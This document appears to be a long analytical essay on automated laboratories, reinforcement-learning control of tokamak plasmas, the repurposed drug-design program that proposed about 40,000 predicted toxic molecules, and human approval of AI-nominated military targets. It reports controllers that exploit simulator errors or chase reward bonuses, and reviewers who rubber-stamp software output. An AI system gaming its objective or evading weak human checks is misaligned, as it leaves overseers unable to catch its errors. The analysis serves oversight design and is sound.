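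*AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, points out that a run can fail without producing an error message, and that the errors in its data then compound as the model updates. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) notes that an instrument whose calibration slowly drifts has the same effect. Repeating the measurement on that instrument won't help, because the new reading will be wrong in the same direction.

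A different kind of measurement is a better safeguard. The tin and antimony case needs a technique that can detect how the atoms are ordered, and in many other cases chemical analysis would rule out some of the possible compounds. Fei and colleagues' program, Dara, searches for every combination of known compounds that fits a pattern well and reports them all, so that an expert or another instrument can decide between them. This is safer than reporting only one, but it slows the loop down. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that a single reward can't show whether the robot carried out an experiment badly or the software chose a bad one, since both lower the score. They want laboratories to report separately how many experiments they attempted, how many were valid and how many claims they confirmed independently.

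Wrong results also persist in the scientific literature. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review published in February 2026, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds, although it may have been written before the correction. *AEGIS* repeated the figure of 41 out of 58 in July. Because models like the A-Lab's learn recipes from published papers, an error that stays in print could enter another laboratory's training data.

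### How often people step in

Szymanski and colleagues report that over a year and a half, an average of 3.9 per cent of operations across the A-Lab's stations ended in a hardware exception, a fault that staff may have to clear by hand. If that means 3.9 per cent of samples, the 353 experiments would have produced about 14 faults in 17 days. If the rate applies separately at each of the three stations, about 40 samples would have had at least one fault, or more than two samples a day. Staff also had to load powders and containers before each series of experiments and clean the sample holders when the supply ran out.

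By 2026 the A-Lab was working at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). The robots still stop when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. A graduate student then gets an alert, often at night, and can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem. The 100-fold figure measures how fast the laboratory runs experiments, and the history of the 2023 paper is a good reason not to treat it as a rate of discovery.

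Many of these stoppages have mundane causes, such as a misplaced vial. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, write that current designs often assume near-perfect automation. A robotic arm may follow fixed coordinates, which work only if every vial is exactly where the programmer expected it. They propose letting a person take over the arm remotely, which shortens the stoppage but still requires someone on call. In their tests, operators used a 3D mouse to finish an interrupted transfer, replace a missing vial holder and pick up a dropped vial. Operators tended to work faster when separate controls handled some of the tilting, though the study had few participants.

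Systems described as autonomous can also differ widely in how much of the work they do. Tobias and Wahab rate the A-Lab and Adam at level 4 of 5 on a scale adapted from self-driving cars, and say that no laboratory has reached level 5. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026), a software agent autonomously decided which samples to measure and in what order, analysed the results and flagged failed transfers. People did all the chemistry, designing and preparing every reaction, and also approved the campaign's limits and switched the agent on.

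### Physical safety

A wrong command in a laboratory can start a fire or release something toxic. *Safe-SDL* (2026) uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the problem that a command can be valid code and still be dangerous to carry out. A chemist at the bench might notice a strange smell or a flask getting too hot, but an unattended laboratory can respond to a danger only if someone anticipated it and added a sensor or a rule for it.

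The simplest protection is to keep hazardous materials out of the search. The A-Lab's designers excluded radioactive elements, mercury and arsenic, and chose only targets that should be stable in air. This works even if the software later behaves badly, but it only protects against the materials the designers exclude. They did not exclude lead, for example, and several of the A-Lab's products contained it.

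Interlocks add a further layer of protection by blocking an action unless some condition holds. For example, an interlock might prevent a furnace from heating while its door is open. Software can apply the same idea to a whole experiment before it starts. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that first runs each protocol in a simulated copy of the laboratory. It rejects the protocol if a container would overflow, a shaker would exceed its maximum speed or two incompatible chemicals would come into contact. The checks in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* control which commands reach the instrument, but they don't assess whether the experiment is hazardous.

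A limit can also act continuously while an experiment runs. *Safe-SDL* proposes a method from control theory that changes a command only as much as safety requires. For a heater with a maximum temperature *T*max, one version of the rule is

permitted heating rate = γ(*T*max − *T*)

where *T* is the current temperature and γ sets how cautious the rule is. With a maximum of 200°C and γ at 0.1 per minute, the heater may warm a sample by 5 degrees a minute at 150°C but by only 1 degree a minute at 190°C. If the planning software asks for 8 degrees a minute at 150°C, the safety layer reduces it to 5. The permitted rate falls to zero at the limit, so the heater can't push the sample past it. The guarantee holds only if the controls have enough influence over the temperature. A reaction that produces its own heat can continue past 200°C with the heater off, unless the laboratory can cool it quickly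 enough.

Robots can also miss hazards that a person would see at once. *PREVENT* (2025) explains that the laser scanners and force sensors on mobile robots do not detect a spill, a contaminated glove or a small vial on the floor, and that a robot may not detect that it has dropped something. These robots carry lithium batteries, which can explode in a fire. The Liverpool group that built the mobile chemist has since developed a camera system that looks for fires, missing protective equipment and people who may have collapsed (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, *Chemist Eye*, 2026).

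Most of this work is based on hypothetical accidents, because public accounts of serious ones in self-driving laboratories are hard to find. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against everything from near-misses to catastrophic failures. Reports may be scarce because small samples and enclosed equipment keep the danger low, because there are still few such laboratories, or because they do not publish their near-misses.

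After a fault, a person or the software has to decide whether it is safe to continue. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory whose software is allowed to restart the equipment after an unexpected error, since most such errors are brief, like a sensor that fails to respond in time. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, the software must wait for a person to confirm at the robot's own computer that the equipment is ready. A student who clears a fault remotely is quicker and avoids any fumes, but can see only what the cameras show.

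## How the stated objective steers plasma controllers and molecule design

Like the software in a self-driving laboratory, every narrow optimiser optimises for whatever its objective function rewards. If the function leaves out something the designers care about, the program does not take it into account, as can happen with controllers for nuclear fusion experiments. If the function rewards harm, a well-built program will be good at finding harmful things, as with a drug-design program whose users deliberately reversed its aim.

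### One network for nineteen coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope tokamaks will one day generate electricity. A tall plasma keeps its heat better than a round one, but if it drifts slightly up or down, the drift grows exponentially unless the magnetic coils push the plasma back.

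Engineers usually use separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and tune them so that they don't interfere with one another. A new shape can mean repeating much of that work. Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and EPFL, a university in Lausanne, replaced the whole set with one neural network and tested it on EPFL's research tokamak, TCV. They reported the results in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022).

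The network receives 92 measurements of magnetic fields and coil currents, along with the targets for that moment, and sets the voltage for each of 19 coils. It does this 10,000 times a second. A conventional controller first creates the plasma and hands control to the network after about a tenth of a second.

To train the network by reinforcement learning, the team had to turn shape, position and current into a single reward. For each aim, the training software compared the simulated plasma with the target and gave a mark between 0 and 1. It then combined the marks in a way that emphasised the worst one. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, a follow-up on the same machine, give one such formula:

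reward = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢe^(α*x*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢe^(α*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the mark for one aim, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and α sets how much the worst mark counts. The reward is an ordinary weighted average when α is 0, and is usually much closer to the lowest mark when α is −5. The table compares two invented plasmas, with all three aims weighted equally.

| Plasma | Shape | Position | Current | Reward at α = 0 | Reward at α = −5 |
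|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Training on the average would favour plasma A, even though its current is badly wrong. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) chose a similar formula in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* because a plain weighted sum lets a controller sacrifice one aim to do better on another.

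An untrained network makes far too many bad choices to learn on a real tokamak, so Degrave and colleagues trained theirs in a simulator. They ran 5,000 simulations in parallel, usually for one to three days. They varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile from one run to the next without giving these values to the network, so it had to learn to cope with the whole range.

A program that maximises its reward in a simulator can also exploit the simulator's errors, by steering towards states where the simulated plasma behaves better than a real one would. The team knew of some regions that the simulator represented badly, and discouraged the network from entering them by adjusting the reward or by stopping the run with a large penalty. TCV's power supplies also have a fault that can make them stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. The team adjusted the reward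 to discourage currents near zero, and the network learned to use a higher voltage to get past that point.

Degrave and colleagues then ran the network on TCV without further training. In a basic test, its typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma current and 0.75 centimetres in the boundary, within their targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. They also trained a new network with different starting conditions and a different reward, and it held two separate plasmas in the vessel for a fifth of a second.

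When the reward covered only position and current, the network produced a rounder plasma, which removed the vertical instability. This solved the problem as stated, but a researcher who wanted a tall plasma and forgot to include shape in the reward would have got a steady plasma of the wrong shape for the experiment.

### Small changes to the reward

A stricter reward does not always produce a more accurate controller. In simulations, Tracey and colleagues tightened the reward on an easy task, holding a plasma in its existing shape, and a hard one, creating two X-points (places at the plasma's edge where magnetic field lines cross) and bringing them together.

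| Reward | Easy task: boundary error | Hard task: X-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.57 cm | 0.67 cm |
| Strict from the start | 0.20 cm | 1.20 cm |
| Standard, then strict | not tested | 0.29 cm |

A strict reward stays close to zero until the plasma is nearly right. The network could still learn from small improvements on the easy task, where the plasma started close to its target, but on the hard task the plasma started far away and most improvements raised the reward too little to guide training. Training with the standard reward before switching to the strict one solved this problem. The network therefore needs a reward that both identifies the best result and guides it there.

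Adishchev and colleagues encountered a different problem while simulating the start of an experiment on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The controller had to lift the plasma off the inner wall, but it could still get a substantial reward for holding the plasma there. They added a bonus for making the transition. The trained controller then stretched the plasma much faster than the schedule required, because the bonus outweighed the reward it lost for errors in shape.

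The researchers suspect that the extra stretching smooths the transition. If so, the controller may have improved on their schedule. In tests with 1,024 sets of targets, it lifted the plasma off the wall in 86 per cent of cases and kept it off until the end in 58 per cent. Most failures involved high currents that may be impossible to reach without extra heating.

### Pressure against the risk of tearing

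Later work used learned controllers to avoid instabilities as well as to hold a shape. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, and heat escapes. This often leads to a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that can damage the machine. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for DIII-D, a large tokamak in San Diego, with the reward

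*R* = β if *T* < *k*, and *R* = *k* − *T* otherwise

where β is a measure of plasma pressure, *T* is the predicted likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds later, and *k* is the highest likelihood that the designers will accept. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and β is 2. The reward is 2 when *T* is 0.49 but −0.01 when *T* is 0.51. The sudden drop makes the controller put stability ahead of pressure.

The team tested three controllers on DIII-D, each with a different *k*. Those with *k* at 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma going until the planned end. The most cautious, with *k* at 0.2, kept the predicted likelihood very low for five seconds and then lost the plasma. It had tried to reduce the heating beams' power as the risk rose, but operators had set a minimum power to keep the plasma in a high-performance state, and the controller had not been trained with that minimum. With only one experiment at each setting,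 the results cannot establish which *k* is best, but they show that a controller can fail under a sensible limit that its training did not include.

### If the controller makes a mistake

Degrave and colleagues warn that penalties during training do not guarantee that a controller will avoid disruptions. For tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of machine protection, such as an interlock or a simpler controller that takes over. Small research machines can often survive a disruption, but according to Seo and colleagues, a few could irreversibly damage ITER, the much larger machine under construction in France.

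PACMAN, a control framework that Princeton researchers built for DIII-D, checks commands just before they reach the machine. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes four stages in which PACMAN collects and checks measurements, predicts what the plasma will do, calculates commands, and finally resolves conflicts between them and enforces hardware limits. The loop takes about 20 milliseconds. People set the goals, but they take seconds to react, so they can't approve each command.

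Hardware limits prevent commands that would overload the equipment, but a permitted command can still be wrong for the plasma. Sensor errors can also lead to wrong commands. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, added a false offset to one energy reading in a simulated plasma to test whether their controller would steer the reading back to its target. They rightly count an appropriate response as a sign of good feedback control, but a controller that fully corrects a false reading leaves the real energy off target by about the size of the offset.

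Stopping a plasma is also harder than stopping activity in a market or a laboratory. A trading firm can cancel its unfilled orders at once, but reducing a plasma's current often brings it closer to several kinds of instability. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns in advance instead of controlling them live, which they consider easier to apply to safety-critical machines. One planned shutdown still ended in a disruption because small errors in the gap between the plasma and the wall made the plasma much less stable. After the team added such errors to the training, later plasmas had similar errors but did not become as unstable.

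A fallback controller also needs a rule for when to take over. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) let a learned controller manage the plasma's height on the Chinese machine for a fixed period, then returned control to the usual system. The learned controller took over in more than ten experiments. In the seven they analysed closely, its error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as the usual controller's, and it used less voltage. In one experiment, the plasma current began to fall during the fixed period, which took the plasma outside the conditions the controller had trained for. The controller became less accurate but stayed in charge because the handover was set for a fixed time, regardless of how well it performed.

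By late 2026, researchers had demonstrated learned magnetic control on at least five tokamaks, according to Adishchev and colleagues. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes its use on one of them, DIII-D. But Xing and colleagues write that conventional feedback is still the standard on most machines, and Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that most machine-learning tools for fusion have been stand-alone demonstrations. PACMAN, an attempt to combine such tools, had run nine experiments by the time of *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025).

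### A drug-design program with its aim reversed

The TCV team could switch from one plasma to two largely by changing the reward. The same flexibility is dangerous if somebody chooses a harmful aim. Drug-design programs propose molecules and rank them by predicted usefulness, normally with a penalty for predicted toxicity. As a test, Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, rewarded predicted toxicity instead, and their program produced about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours.

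The researchers made none of the molecules. Their result is a list of predictions, and critics object that it shows little about how easily someone could make a weapon. A model's predictions may be wrong, particularly for molecules unlike those it learned from, and a search that keeps only the highest scores will tend to include molecules the model overrated along with those it scored correctly. Anyone who wanted to use such a list would still need expertise, equipment and materials.

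These objections are good reasons not to assume that all 40,000 candidates would work as weapons. They offer less reassurance about the future, because better prediction would remove some of the errors and automated laboratories may reduce the skilled work required. The experiment shows that a program designed to avoid harmful molecules can search for them after a small change, with no new scientific discovery.

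Plasma researchers worry about mistakes, such as a controller making a plasma rounder than its designers wanted. The designers can notice the difference, correct the reward and train the controller again. When the drug-design program's objective was reversed, the program did what its users asked, so better testing would only have confirmed that it worked. Preventing deliberate misuse therefore depends more on who can use the program, what it has learned and who will manufacture its designs.

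### Access, data and manufacture

Most recent proposals concern biological design tools, such as models that design proteins. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, recommends matching access to risk. Developers would first rate how dangerous a tool could be, then decide who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify that person. Users could work through an online interface that the developer oversees, instead of downloading the model. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans similar tiers of access for its platform of data and tools.

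*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes three levels of user checks, modelled on the rules that require banks to verify their customers. It argues that blocking particular keywords or outputs works poorly in biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

Verification would keep out some people with no plausible reason to use a tool. It would probably not have stopped Urbina's team, who were qualified researchers with a legitimate use for their program. To catch a user like that, a developer would also have to monitor what the user asks the tool to do. NTI favours managed access partly because it allows this monitoring. But companies may object to a developer watching their confidential research.

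Restrictions on data take effect earlier. It is harder for a model to learn a dangerous skill if its developers never had the most relevant data, and this protection remains even if someone copies the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares NTI's framework with a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data. The main difficulties are that nobody can recall data that is already public, and that the same data may help researchers develop vaccines and treatments.

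The last opportunity to intervene comes when somebody orders the physical material. Companies that make DNA can check the customer and compare the order with known hazards. Like a pre-trade control, this screening comes between a decision and its effect, and it applies whatever software produced the design. It is less reliable for new designs than for familiar hazards. NTI has developed a standard for attaching information about a sequence's intended function, to help these companies judge designs made with AI tools.

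None of these biological safeguards would necessarily cover a program like Urbina's. The main restrictions in chemistry apply to substances and their use. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production of any toxic chemical as a weapon, however its maker found it, and governments control trade in certain listed chemicals.

### The case against restricting design tools

Restrictions on software may hinder honest researchers more than they hinder attackers. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out that these tools need less computing power than large language models and are often built by open-source developers. Rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power would therefore miss many of them. A new access rule also can't remove the copies of a public tool that people already have.

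Verification can be especially burdensome for researchers at small or little-known institutions. NTI's answer is to apply transparent criteria consistently, but somebody still has to judge each application, and a delay can matter during an outbreak. Critics can also reasonably ask how much security a restriction adds if manufacturing is much harder than design.

The US National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) favours an "if-then" approach over blanket limits based on hypothetical risks. Governments would decide in advance which new capabilities or data should lead to which safeguards, and impose a safeguard only when its condition was met. This avoids restricting tools that pose little danger, but it depends on someone detecting a dangerous capability before the tool is public, because access rules would be too late after that. A series of posts that includes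 *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) discusses the report.

The objections are strongest against limits on tools that are already widely available. They are weaker against managed access to an unusually capable new tool, which its developer can still control, and weakest against checks at the point of manufacture. Those checks let researchers design whatever they like on a computer, and they also cover people who use old copies of a tool or no AI at all.

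## Whether a person approving each decision can catch the errors

An officer who approves a strike or a DNA company that checks an order may be the last one able to stop a mistake. People can oversee an agent before, during or after it acts. With approval, the agent proposes an act and waits for a person to agree. With supervision, it acts unless a person stops it. With review, people examine its acts afterwards and can only change what happens next.

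Approval and supervision differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Nominated targets aren't attacked if the officer ignores them, whereas a missile-defence battery in automatic mode fires unless its crew stop it. Approval is therefore safer unless a delay would do more harm than a mistaken act, as with an incoming missile. An army can move from approval to supervision without changing its rules if its officers begin to approve everything that doesn't look odd.

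### What a reviewer needs

To catch errors, a reviewer needs enough time, information that didn't come from the software, the skill to judge it, and the freedom to refuse. The Patriot crew who shot down a British jet in 2003 were free to hold their fire but had little information to check the software's label against. The Citigroup trader who clicked "OK" on a $196 billion order had the correct information on the screen and approved the order anyway.

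Reviewers can easily mistake the information a program used for independent evidence that the program is right. If a program flags a house because a suspect's phone was there, and the officer's screen shows the phone record as supporting evidence, the record will match the program's conclusion because the program relied on it. At Minab, a reviewer who compared the proposed target with the main intelligence database would have wrongly confirmed that the school was a naval base.

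Even when officers can reject a target, they will probably do so less often if they have to justify each refusal but not each approval, or if their commander expects a certain number of targets a day. One officer said the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold on days without enough targets. If that is true, the reviewers would have known which answer their superiors wanted.

### Seventy-two seconds each

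Suppose software nominates 100 targets an hour and two officers divide the work equally. Each has 50 nominations to judge in 3,600 seconds, which leaves 72 seconds for each one and no time for a break. If 10 of the 100 are wrong and the officers catch 30 per cent of those, 7 wrong nominations pass. If they catch 80 per cent, 2 pass. With *n* nominations, a share *e* of them wrong, and reviewers who catch a share *c* of the wrong ones,

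wrong approvals = *ne*(1 − *c*)

The table keeps the two officers and the 10 per cent error rate but changes the number of nominations.

| Nominations an hour | Time for each | Wrong | Pass if officers catch 30% | Pass if officers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 72 seconds | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 seconds | 100 | 70 | 20 |

In practice *c* is likely to fall as *n* rises. Officers with 12 minutes for each target might catch 80 per cent of the errors and pass one wrong nomination every five hours. If the same officers had 72 seconds for each target and caught only 30 per cent, they would pass seven wrong nominations an hour, which is 35 times as many mistakes from ten times as many nominations.

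Requiring both officers to approve every nomination would help less than one might expect, and would leave each officer only 36 seconds per nomination. Even if each still caught 30 per cent of the errors and their mistakes were independent, 4.9 of the 10 wrong nominations would pass (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Two people looking at the same screen will tend to miss the same things, so the real figure would be closer to 7.

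Real operations may run at a similar pace. Vice Admiral Whitworth praised a team of 20 and credited Maven with 1,000 decisions an hour. If a team of that size shared those decisions, each person would also have 72 seconds per decision. According to Just Security, over 1,000 targets were reportedly selected in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about 42 an hour, but the time available to review each one can't be calculated without knowing how many people checked them.

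### The 20-second claim

The best-known figure for review time in a real war is about 20 seconds per target, in Gaza. An officer told +972 Magazine that he normally gave each person marked by Lavender that long before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). An officer the magazine calls B., who may be the same person, said somebody had to verify a target "for just a few seconds", according to Common Dreams. The Guardian's coverage isn't independent confirmation, because the magazine shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

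The Israeli military responded that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It has also said that analysts must independently verify every target. Neither statement specifies how long a review takes, so an officer who approved a name after looking at it for 20 seconds would still count as having made the decision.

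In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin challenge the reports of decisions within seconds more directly, calling them "likely incorrect". Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But both explanations can be true, because a commander can accept a low confidence level while his staff spend 20 seconds on each name. The 20-second figure is believable as one officer's description of his own work early in the war, but it is weak evidence of how long the average check took across the army.

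If the description is accurate, what the officers checked is as worrying as how little time they took. Checking that a target is male can catch a woman the software listed by mistake, but it cannot catch a male civil servant or a man using a militant's old phone. Since the army was looking mostly for men, Lavender's mistakes were probably mostly men, and the check would have removed fewer than half of them. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names on Lavender's reported list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

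Such speed need not be a psychological failing if, as the officers said, the army did not require a closer look. Kahn and colleagues point out that when an organisation's procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator. Training officers to be more sceptical would do little if their orders still allowed them to skip the check.

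The commander of Israel's Unit 8200 wrote in 2021 of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, in a passage that Progressive Hub reprints. Software can speed up finding targets without weakening any safeguard, but some of the delay in approving them is the time a person needs to check them.

### The Washington hearing

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The session appears to have been the hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research organisations and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a targeting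 software company, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' case than of how officers spend their time.

The Pentagon had made the opposite case to the House Armed Services Committee in May. Stanley (2026) testified that before Maven, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny signs of a threat. Exhausted analysts miss things, so software that points them to the right moment can strengthen their judgement. This is a good argument for using software to search. It would also be an argument that software improves approval if commanders used the hours saved for verification, but Stanley also presented faster targeting as a benefit, and any time used to speed up targeting is not available for verification.

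After the Minab strike, Democratic members of Congress Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Congress would learn little from a "yes" to the second question unless it also learned what that person had looked at and for how long.

### Experiments on automation bias

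Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The largest experiment on it in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

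After they answered, most participants received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer, except in rounds without advice.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, the rate varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20 per cent among those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points, while describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by less than 2.

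Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The curve fits that explanation, but it shows how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who ignored all advice would have a rate of zero and would look immune to automation bias, even though they had also rejected correct advice.

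In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer from the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
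| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same error, predicted rate when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not change answer after correct AI advice, share of rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told that an adviser had been extensively tested, but this description had little effect on the young civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the difference, though they can't prove it.

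Differences in skill may also explain the gap. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, so they had almost no basis for rejecting bad advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when AI was less familiar.

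The last row of the table needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues treat it as rejection of correct advice and conclude that this is much more common than automation bias. They write that they counted only rounds where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 45 per cent of them, would produce about 1,580 rounds with advice in total, close to the 1,592 they counted. The figures for the cadets match in the same way. The count therefore seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with a correct first answer and the participant had no reason to change it. If so, participants rejected good advice much less often than 45 per cent of the time.

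The experiment may also overstate how well human reviewers catch errors. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an officer with a target list sees the machine's answer first. The experiment lasted only ten rounds, while an officer may work a twelve-hour shift. The AI was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. An earlier research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies.

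Reviewers' growing trust can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose a program makes 10 mistakes in 100 decisions and its reviewers catch 80 per cent of the mistakes, so 2 get through. An improved version makes only 4 mistakes, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch 30 per cent, so 2.8 get through on average.

Professional training does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course in using AI. Half received diagnostic advice from a language model, with errors deliberately planted in the advice for three of six cases. They scored 73 per cent on average, while the doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored 85 per cent. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were doing familiar work and had far longer than 72 seconds.

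### When people reject good advice

A person can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

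*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Adding a person tended to hurt performance where the AI was better, though adding the AI tended to help where people were better.

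Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrules it in 15. If 4 of those changes correct a mistake and 11 replace a right answer with a wrong one, the program and reviewer together are right in 83 cases, 7 fewer than the program alone.

But total accuracy is the wrong standard for targeting. The reviewer in this example made the army miss up to 11 valid targets, some of which it may find again, and prevented up to 4 attacks on the wrong people. Many would accept that trade-off. The Vincennes is different because the crew's error was to attack. A rule that lets a person veto a strike but never authorise one against the software's warning would prevent that kind of error and keep the benefit of human refusal. It would also block attacks when the warning was false.

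### Green's argument against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology-policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people cannot reliably provide this oversight and that requiring it makes matters worse. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, when it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon the system. The agency and the software's maker can also shift blame to the employee who approved the decision.

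Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives decided whether to allow the system. Human Rights Watch (2026) goes further and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until governments have adopted adequate rules.

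Approval has some value even when it catches few errors. It slows the system to a pace that people can follow, it can leave a record of who agreed to what, and it makes a particular person answerable. Removing it would leave most armies with fewer checks, because few would replace it with the public scrutiny that Green wants.

The strength of this reply depends on how the approval is carried out. A 20-second check slows an army very little. A record is useful only if it includes what the reviewer saw, and the American military could not say whether AI had contributed to the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq. Holding a person responsible is fair only if that person had a real chance to refuse. Green's objection is strongest when an agency offers approval as its main evidence that a system is safe, and much weaker when approval is one check on a system that has already been tested.

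### Markets, targets and laboratories

Nobody can approve trades one at a time. The faulty program at Knight Capital in 2012 made roughly 1,500 trades a second, and at 72 seconds each, a reviewer would need 30 hours to check one second of trading. People can still approve a large order before an algorithm divides it, set the algorithm's limits, and stop the algorithm. Market halts give them a few minutes to look for errors. Review afterwards is more useful in finance than in war, because a firm can often pay for the damage.

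A person can approve each military target, except against threats such as incoming missiles, but armies tend to rush the approval, partly by choice. A building that has stood for ten years will usually still be there after another hour of checking, while a moving vehicle may not be, so a single time limit for both makes little sense.

In most laboratories, a person has time to approve each experiment. The A-Lab, which bakes powders to make new compounds, tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each would need three and a half hours a day. Faster laboratories would need more time, and no one could approve each decision of a plasma controller that sets voltages 10,000 times a second. But approving recipes would not have prevented the A-Lab's best-known mistakes, which arose when software interpreted the results. One chemist could have checked the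 41 claimed successes in about a week, spending an hour on each.

### Designs that help

The simplest improvement is to cap how many nominations reach the reviewing officers. If a proper check takes ten minutes, two officers can handle 12 an hour, and the software should hold back the rest. A quota that officers must fill would instead push them to approve more. Commanders will dislike the cap when they think real targets are waiting. They can raise it by adding officers, and 100 nominations an hour would need 17.

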